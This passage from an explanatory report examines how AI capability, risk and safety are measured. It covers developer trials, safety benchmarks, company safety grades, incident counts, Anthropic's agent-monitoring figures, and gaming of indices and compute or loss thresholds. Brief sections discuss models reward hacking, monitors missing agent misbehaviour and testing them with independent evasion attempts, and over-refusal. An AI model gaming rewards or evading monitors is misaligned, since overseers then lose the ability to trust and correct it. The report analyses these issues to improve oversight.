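A second experiment, which METR reported on in February 2026, suggested instead that AI saved developers time. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial missed the largest gains. As AI becomes more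 useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, which makes this kind of trial less reliable.

### Records of work inside AI companies

AI companies can observe real work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses data on the coding agents that the company's researchers work with. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An overall success rate would therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks researchers assigned.

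Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Suppose agents complete 75% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and researchers give them 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The overall success rate is 65%. A year later, agents complete 85% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, but half of the tasks are now hard. The overall rate falls to 62.5%, although the agents got better at both kinds.

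A reported success rate also depends on how the company counts success. The Rundown AI notes that an earlier OpenAI report left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If 40 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 25 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 53%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 65%.

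In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used such company data as a criterion for the ECI, converting models' ECI scores into METR time horizons at 80% success and comparing them with horizons calculated from real use. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the ECI implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

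A gap this large is good evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job one can safely delegate. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks overstate ability by a factor of 33, because Naam's conversion adds its own errors and an 80% threshold is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could have completed, as Naam also discusses. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 in METR's formula has an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, whatever their length, the model has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which it does only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon therefore falls by a factor of ten with no change in its ability.

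### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Some researchers have turned paid work into tests that anyone can run on many models. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three of these tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Grading | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual | 29 hours | Experts compare the result with the freelancer's | 4% |
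| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI model checks a rubric | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 74% |

Models did better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones, so scores don't simply fall as tasks get longer. The model also has more to sort out for itself in APEX-Agents, which mixes the files a task needs with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built with professionals averaging 14 years of experience, supplies only the files needed. None of the three tests lets the model ask the client a question or revise its work after feedback, so Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people can delegate more tasks, not that AI can replace whole jobs.

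Even comparing a model's work with a professional's requires deciding how to count ties. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its GDPval comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by 10 points if only wins count and by 3 if ties count as wins.

A newer test, described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranks the leading models differently from Epoch AI's staff tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. Both rankings can be right, because a chip designer and a research institute need different things, but an index that exactly predicted one would get the other wrong.

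### Three explanations for a gap

When models do worse at real work than an index predicts, the benchmarks may leave out part of the job. Most of the evidence above fits this explanation. Models fail mainly where they have to judge what matters, both in planning experiments at Epoch AI and in designing evaluations for METR. OpenAI's figures show large differences between kinds of task within one company, which a general obstacle in the workplace would not easily produce.

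The workplace can also limit what a model achieves, for example by denying it access to files or software. In the Remote Labor Index's first tests, models had one hour and few suitable programs, and some professional software, such as Photoshop, didn't run on the system. The organisers later allowed much more time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. That suggests the limits weren't the main cause of the low score, although Photoshop was still missing. Limits shared by every model also can't explain why one does better than another, as in Epoch AI's November test, unless the set-up suits one of them better.

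Finally, the outcome measure may be poor, as with the developers' wrong estimates of their own speed, the tasks they held back and the uncertain outcomes in OpenAI's charts. Using AI graders to save money can add another fault. Hong found that models ranked their own output above better human work, so an index that relies on AI judges could agree with an AI-graded outcome because both share this bias.

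| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks leave out part of the job | Grade each step of the job separately | Models fail mostly at steps that no benchmark in the index tests |
| The workplace limits use | Give the same model more access, time or better tools | It completes more of the same tasks |
| The outcome measure is poor | Have new experts regrade the work without knowing who or what produced it | The results change, or the experts disagree widely |

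The explanations can all be true at once, and a company can estimate how much each contributes. Suppose the index predicts that a model will complete 60% of the company's tasks, but managers accept only 30%. The company gives the model access to the files that employees use, and acceptance rises to 45%. Independent experts then regrade the rejected work and find that another 5% of all the tasks were acceptable. Access accounts for 15 points of the original 30-point gap, and grading for 5. The remaining 10 points may come from abilities the index doesn't test, which the company can try to identify by examining the failed tasks.

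## Measuring risk and safety

A company can check a capability index against the work its staff do every week, but an index of AI risk can't be checked this way because the outcomes that worry people most have not happened. Risk also depends on more than capability. For example, the risk that someone uses a model to attack a city's water supply depends on whether the model can help (capability), whether it complies with the request (propensity), whether filters and account checks stop the attempt (safeguards), how many people try (exposure) and how much damage an attack does (severity).

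In the simplest case these parts multiply:

expected harm = attempts × P(able) × P(complies) × P(safeguards miss) × harm per success.

Each probability applies to the attempts that got past the previous stage. If people make 10,000 attempts a year, the model can help with half of them, it complies with a fifth of those, and the safeguards miss one in a hundred, then 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 10 attempts succeed. If the safeguards stop working, 1,000 succeed.

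A change in one part can also raise some risks while lowering others. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but can do more harm if someone malicious uses them.

The worst outcomes have never happened, so their probability can't be estimated from past frequency. Car insurers can count millions of crashes, but someone estimating the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe has only about four years of widely used chatbots and no catastrophes. Even if that chance had stayed constant, four years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any yearly chance up to 53%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. But the models change every few months, so the early years are weak evidence about the next one.

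### What an average hides

In the water supply example, the model's limited ability stops 50% of attempts, its refusals stop 80% of the remainder, and the safeguards stop 99% of what is left. An index that averaged these three rates would give 76%. If the safeguards stopped working, the index would fall moderately, to 43%, although successful attacks would rise a hundredfold.

Averages also fail when an attacker can choose between several routes. For two hypothetical models, the table gives the share of dangerous requests that their safeguards block.

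| Route | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 99% | 70% |
| Programming interface | 99% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning service | 12% | 70% |
| Mean | 70% | 70% |
| Minimum | 12% | 70% |

An attacker who finds model A's weak route succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 30% for model B. The minimum reflects this difference, which the mean doesn't show. A geometric mean would give A a score of 49%, which is low enough to signal a problem but still overstates its safety. The mean would be the right measure only if attackers picked their routes at random.

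The right formula therefore depends on how the harm would happen. A product suits barriers that an attempt must pass one after another, and a minimum suits alternative routes open to a determined attacker. The product can understate the risk, because one trick may defeat both the model's refusals and the filter behind it. An index builder who doesn't know which case applies would do better to publish the components separately.

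### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark measures how acceptably a model behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or treats men and women alike. It mostly measures propensity and provides little information about exposure or severity.

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything other than capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 capability benchmarks, and correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. Researchers commonly used MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades conversations, and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment, or how well a system follows people's wishes. MT-Bench correlated with the capability score at 0.79 and Chatbot Arena at 0.62. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average, so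 MT-Bench and Arena were about as closely related to capability as capability benchmarks were to one another. Gringras and Salahshoor later used Arena ratings to check a capability index, which fits this result better than using them to measure alignment.

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability, since a model that knows more medicine may well give safer medical advice. Nor does a low correlation prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The study's figures are dated because the models it tested are now old, but its recommendation to report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability still applies.

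In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) also compared safety benchmarks with one another. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They then dropped four saturated benchmarks and four on which answer formatting had distorted the results, and calculated how similarly each remaining pair ranked the models.

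Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection often had near-zero or negative correlations with others of the same label. A good result on one bias benchmark therefore gives little reason to expect a good result on another. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, consistent with the 2024 finding.

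The labels "refusal" and "over-refusal" did separate benchmarks as intended. A model scores higher on refusal benchmarks by turning down harmful requests, and lower on over-refusal benchmarks by turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. This is good discriminant evidence, but it is also a reason not to average the two scores. A model that refuses everything would score 100 on refusal and 0 on over-refusal, and a model that refuses nothing would score the reverse, so both would average 50.

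The correlation between two benchmarks often depended more on how they were scored than on the concept they were meant to measure. Desai and colleagues predicted these correlations from whether two benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, sharing a label no longer raised the correlation. Two safety scores from AI judges may therefore agree because they were produced in the same way, rather than because they measure the same concept.

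They also examined BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report no other bias result when they release a model, so an apparent fall in bias may be an improvement in reasoning.

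Weak agreement doesn't show that the benchmarks are badly made. Safety may be formative, like the Apgar score, which adds up five different signs in a newborn. What counts as a safe answer can also depend on the user and the setting. The study covers only single exchanges, not agents that act over many steps. But its results held both for models from before October 2024 and for models from after it, so they aren't confined to old models. The results are good evidence against treating benchmarks as interchangeable just because they share a label.

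### Grades for companies

Benchmarks don't cover company practices such as letting outsiders test models or protecting employees who report dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on these practices as well. The July edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

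The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the domains they knew, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an existential safety indicator counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

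| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

An A is worth 4.0 on the institute's scale, a B− 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a D− 0.7 and an F zero. The published grades match the scores only if the institute rounds down. The last column shows the grades if scores were rounded to the nearest grade instead. One company would then fail instead of three, and OpenAI, whose grade fell from C+ to C since the last edition, would have kept its C+. The order of the companies is the same either way, so the scores are more informative than the letters.

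The overall mean also hides weak domains. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Grading each company by its worst domain would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

The Future of Life Institute's index largely measures the safety practices that companies disclose. The institute says that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A company with strong but secret safeguards could therefore get a lower grade than one with moderate, well-documented safeguards. The index doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Some indicators measure safety even less directly. One records whether a company answered the institute's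 own survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. xAI fell from 4th place to 7th in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, so part of its fall may reflect missing answers.

A grade for safety practices doesn't measure risk, because risk also depends on what a company's models can do. A company graded C+ whose model can break into most computer systems may pose more danger than a company graded F whose model can't. The three companies with the best grades also make some of the most capable models. Their grades could be higher because they take more care, or because they have more staff to write documents. Nine companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

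The index is still useful because it collects companies' promises in one place and records when companies withdraw them. This edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached danger thresholds. Thirty-five of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition, which makes it easier to compare results over time. The experts grade against absolute standards, so every company could improve at once. The institute also publishes the evidence and the survey answers, but it keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out how much the experts disagreed. Publishing the grades without names would show whether a gap like the one between Anthropic's 2.66 and OpenAI's 2.28 is larger than the disagreement between experts.

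### Counting incidents

Incident counts are based on harm that has occurred or nearly occurred. Stanford's AI Index takes its incident figures from the AI Incident Database, whose editors document cases from public reports and number each one. RockCyber quotes 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

Such a rise can depend heavily on the editors' work, as more recent numbers show. The database added 108 cases from November 2025 to January 2026, according to its roundup for those months, then 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the 148 cases come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and these 15 make up more than a third of the increase over the previous batch. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of fake election videos in Kosovo prompted a search through older local news. The batch also includes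 a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

Deliberate searches make the record more complete by finding harm in small countries that would otherwise go unseen, but the record is then a poor measure of change over time. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) adds that the database's figures for past years keep changing, so the count for a given year may depend on when it was downloaded.

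The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to classify events. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles from around the world into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident has caused harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. The software repeats the sorting for each article and gives the event the most common label among its articles. This check matters because so few events are incidents or hazards. If about 10 of 1,000 are, wrongly accepting 1% of the other 990 would roughly double the count.

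In early December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The OECD's description of its method gives the daily average as around 10 in one place and 30 in another, or about 3,650 or 10,950 a year. Articles that appear more than four days after an event may be entered as a separate case, so a long-running story can count more than once. The method also changed in November 2024, and the OECD is still reprocessing older cases. An unweighted total counts one of the newest entries, a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT, the same as a death.

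Neither count has a denominator. The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported.

If use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter and the share of harms that journalists report rises by half, the count of reported incidents grows by a factor of 2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.25, even though each use has become safer. The AI Incident Database's maintainers expect reports to grow as more people use more systems. To calculate a rate, analysts would need the number of conversations or agent actions for the whole industry, as analysts of driverless cars use miles driven.

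The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news measures journalists' interest in AI, not people's use of it. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes. If a theme goes from 100 of 1,000 reports to 150 of 3,000, its share falls from 10% to 5% even though the number of reports on it rises by half.

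Incident records are better for learning what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does. A regulator can use them to find harms that benchmarks don't test for, such as fake kidnapping calls that use a cloned voice.

### Anthropic's figures from inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own figures for the three measurements it proposes. These measurements capture some parts of risk more closely than news reports can.

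Anthropic measures AI's share of its research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL4, where AI leads, a person sets the goal and checks the result, and AI does most of the rest. The Chinese news article *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) gives Anthropic's example of an engineer who hands Claude a report of an overnight data failure and tells it to fix the problem. Claude finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, and reruns the job. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 (AI collaborates) or higher, and none was at AL5.

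According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and arranged them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

Anthropic acknowledges that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective. More than 64% of the work was rated AL3, so if another judge rated a tenth of that one level higher, the share led by AI would rise from 26% to about 32%. A share above a threshold can also jump after a modest underlying change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them to AL4 at the same time. The figures are decent evidence that AI took on much more of the work in six months, but they don't show that research became 26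 times as automated, or how much faster it went.

Unlike incident counts, the oversight figures include a denominator. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform. Its monitoring system checked every action before the agent carried it out, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

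A low blocking rate can mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. At 0.002%, the monitor blocked roughly 20,000 of a billion actions. If all of those were dangerous, the monitor missed about 2,200 dangerous actions if it catches 90% of them, and 180,000 if it catches only 10%. Coverage of 100% doesn't distinguish these cases, because it means only that every action passed through the monitor. To tell them apart, somebody has to plant known misbehaviour and publish how much of it the monitor finds.

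Anthropic found that in the week from 13 to 20 July, safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for research led by AI. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training leading models, so the share doesn't measure total effort on safety. That week may also have been unusual. If safety research uses 6 of 100 units of computing power and a large training run adds another 50, the safety share falls to 4% without any cut in safety work.

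### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic says it plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR had less access when it studied research speed at Anthropic. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are trusting METR.

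Other companies would have to publish comparable figures before anyone could rank them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The table shows what people outside the companies can check now and what they would need to check more. Its last three rows draw on a Korean summary of Anthropic's proposal, 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

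| Indicator | What outsiders can check now | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks | Results on released models, by running the tests again | Access to unreleased models |
| AI Safety Index | The published evidence and survey answers | Inspection of company practice; individual grades |
| Incident counts | The reports behind each case | Total use, and harms that nobody reported |
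| Share of research led by AI | The published method | A common method; judging by outsiders or another company's model |
| Oversight of agents | The published totals | Detection rates for known misbehaviour; independent attempts to evade the monitor |
| Allocation of computing | The published shares | Definitions of the categories; a random sample to classify again |

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor with access to the records could reclassify a random sample of 2,000 equally large computing jobs. If 6% were safety research, the true share would probably be between 5% and 7%. The auditor would still need a rule for work with two purposes, such as a method that makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

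## When an index becomes a target or a limit

An index is easiest to trust when nobody gains or loses from its value. Once a high rank attracts investors, or a high score can delay a product, the people who supply the data have a reason to change the result. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People usually shorten this to Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

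The social psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics in 1976. In what is now called Campbell's law, he added that pressure to improve a number damages the activity it measures. When teachers drill pupils for one test, they make the test a worse measure and teach less of everything else.

Suppose a government judges a hospital by the share of emergency patients whom doctors see within four hours, and the true figure is 80%. Staff could falsify the data by recording some late patients as on time, which an auditor could catch by comparing the records with other evidence. The hospital could also move doctors from its wards to the emergency department. The figure would really rise, to 90%, but patients on the wards would wait longer, and an auditor would notice only by measuring something the government doesn't count. Or the hospital could publish the figure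 for its best month. That figure would be true, so an auditor would need to know about the months the hospital left out.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

For years the World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. They worked for a law firm hired by the Bank and interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank employees.

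In October 2017 the finished ranking put China 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained about the country's rank, and the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Senior managers had the team look for ways to raise China's position. Adding Hong Kong's data would have moved China up to 70th, but management rejected this for political reasons. Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai would have helped other countries too. A small group then searched for data points open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them, on starting a business, credit law and taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, which put it back in 78th place.

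At least one of these changes was defensible by itself, because experts disagreed about the effect of the credit law. But the group was selecting results as much as falsifying them, because it reopened doubtful judgements for one country after seeing its rank and kept the changes that improved it.

A draft list for the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second. A director told the team to get Jordan out of first place. A staff member checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It also changed the data for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system, but this did not affect that country's rank.

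After employees reported irregularities in June 2020, the Bank paused the report. The World Bank (2021) discontinued it on 16 September 2021.

### Relabelled research spending in China

Tax rules can have a similar effect on research statistics. China taxes certified high-tech companies at 15% instead of the usual 25%. To qualify under the 2008 rules, a large company had to report spending more than 3% of its revenue on R&D, a medium one more than 4% and a small one more than 6%.

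Suppose a large company has revenue of 1,000 million yuan, a profit of 100 million and R&D spending of 27 million, which is 3 million short of the threshold. If it reclassifies 3 million yuan of office costs as R&D, its profit stays the same and its tax bill falls from 25 million to 15 million.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found signs in tax returns that companies were relabelling administrative costs as R&D. Many companies reported R&D just above the threshold for a tax cut, and their other administrative costs dropped sharply there. The researchers estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. This figure comes from a model of how companies respond to the tax, so it is less certain than the pattern in the returns.

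The tax cut raised reported R&D in 2011 by 25% among large companies and 10% among small ones. Only part of this increase was relabelling, because companies also did more real research. Anyone who takes the reported figures at face value would overestimate China's research effort and underestimate the productivity gain from each yuan of research. Chen and colleagues believe that earlier studies made the second mistake.

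### Leaderboards and public benchmarks

AI developers have the same incentives, because customers and investors look at leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few developers privately tested many versions of their models on the voting site Chatbot Arena. They could withdraw the other scores and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

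If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error of 10 points, the best rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions' true quality varies as much as the errors do, the best rating will be about 28 points above the average, and only half of that lead will be luck. In that case, private testing helps a developer find a better model as well as a luckier score. Counting only votes cast after release can remove the luck. LMArena promises improvements to the site in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

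Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation, and in April 2025 it ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the first model was customised. The votes were all real, but the rating was for a model that customers couldn't get.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can raise scores even if nobody intends it. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. Many leading models showed little or no drop. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between models even when the benchmark measures the best ones fairly.

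### Training compute as a legal threshold

A company that wants a high rank tries to make its model look capable, but under a legal limit it benefits from making the model look less capable. Existing laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models with a threshold of 10^26, as did an American executive order that is no longer in force.

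*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as an indicator for regulators because it tracks a model's loss, capabilities and risks. A developer can also calculate it before training begins, when no benchmark score exists yet.

This relationship has weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training, pretraining, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate training data and to teach models to reason, and the rules often don't count it. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^25 to produce its training data with an older model. The total exceeds 10^26 only if regulators count both.

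In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, but a law that applied only to models above 10^26 operations would not have covered them. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

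This can happen without anyone gaming the threshold. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 9 × 10^26 operations today can be matched in two years by one that takes 10^26. Legislators can lower the threshold to keep up, and Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. But a lower threshold also covers more models that are weak by current standards, so Anthropic's proposal adds conditions on revenue and spending.

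### How pretraining loss works

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different basis for limits in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives token i a probability p_i, the loss over N tokens is

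loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i.

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

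OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. From there, at the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

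*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. Loss is also an imprecise guide to capability. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the ECI did not speed up nearly as much as the loss did.

Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone, such as developing a successor to reading models' written reasoning. Loss is useful for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as quickly as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement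 learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and which may bring its own risks.

### Anthropic's three objections

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss values and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it.

Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table combines the companies' losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the losses are comparable only within a company.

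| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. The index belongs to a competitor of OpenAI, but the choice of index can hardly explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI's public index also puts o3 at about 147.

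Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. For example, they could change the last phase of pretraining or add a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a worse figure would not hurt sales. By contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it to lower its score on a capability index.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some tokens in the test a probability of zero. In a milder version, a model gives 1% of the tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens contributes 20.7 to the sum, so the loss rises by about 0.2, which is more than the whole improvement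 from GPT-4o to OpenAI's November model.

Even honest companies would need a common unit for measuring loss. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose model A splits 1,000 words into 1,300 tokens with a loss of 0.80 each, and model B splits them into 1,950 tokens with a loss of 0.60 each. B has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 1,170 and A's is 1,040, so A predicts the text better. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters solves this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a shared test text.

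The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. When rewards contain mistakes, a model can learn to get high scores without doing what people want. Models with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated audits. 机器之心 reports misalignment scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better).

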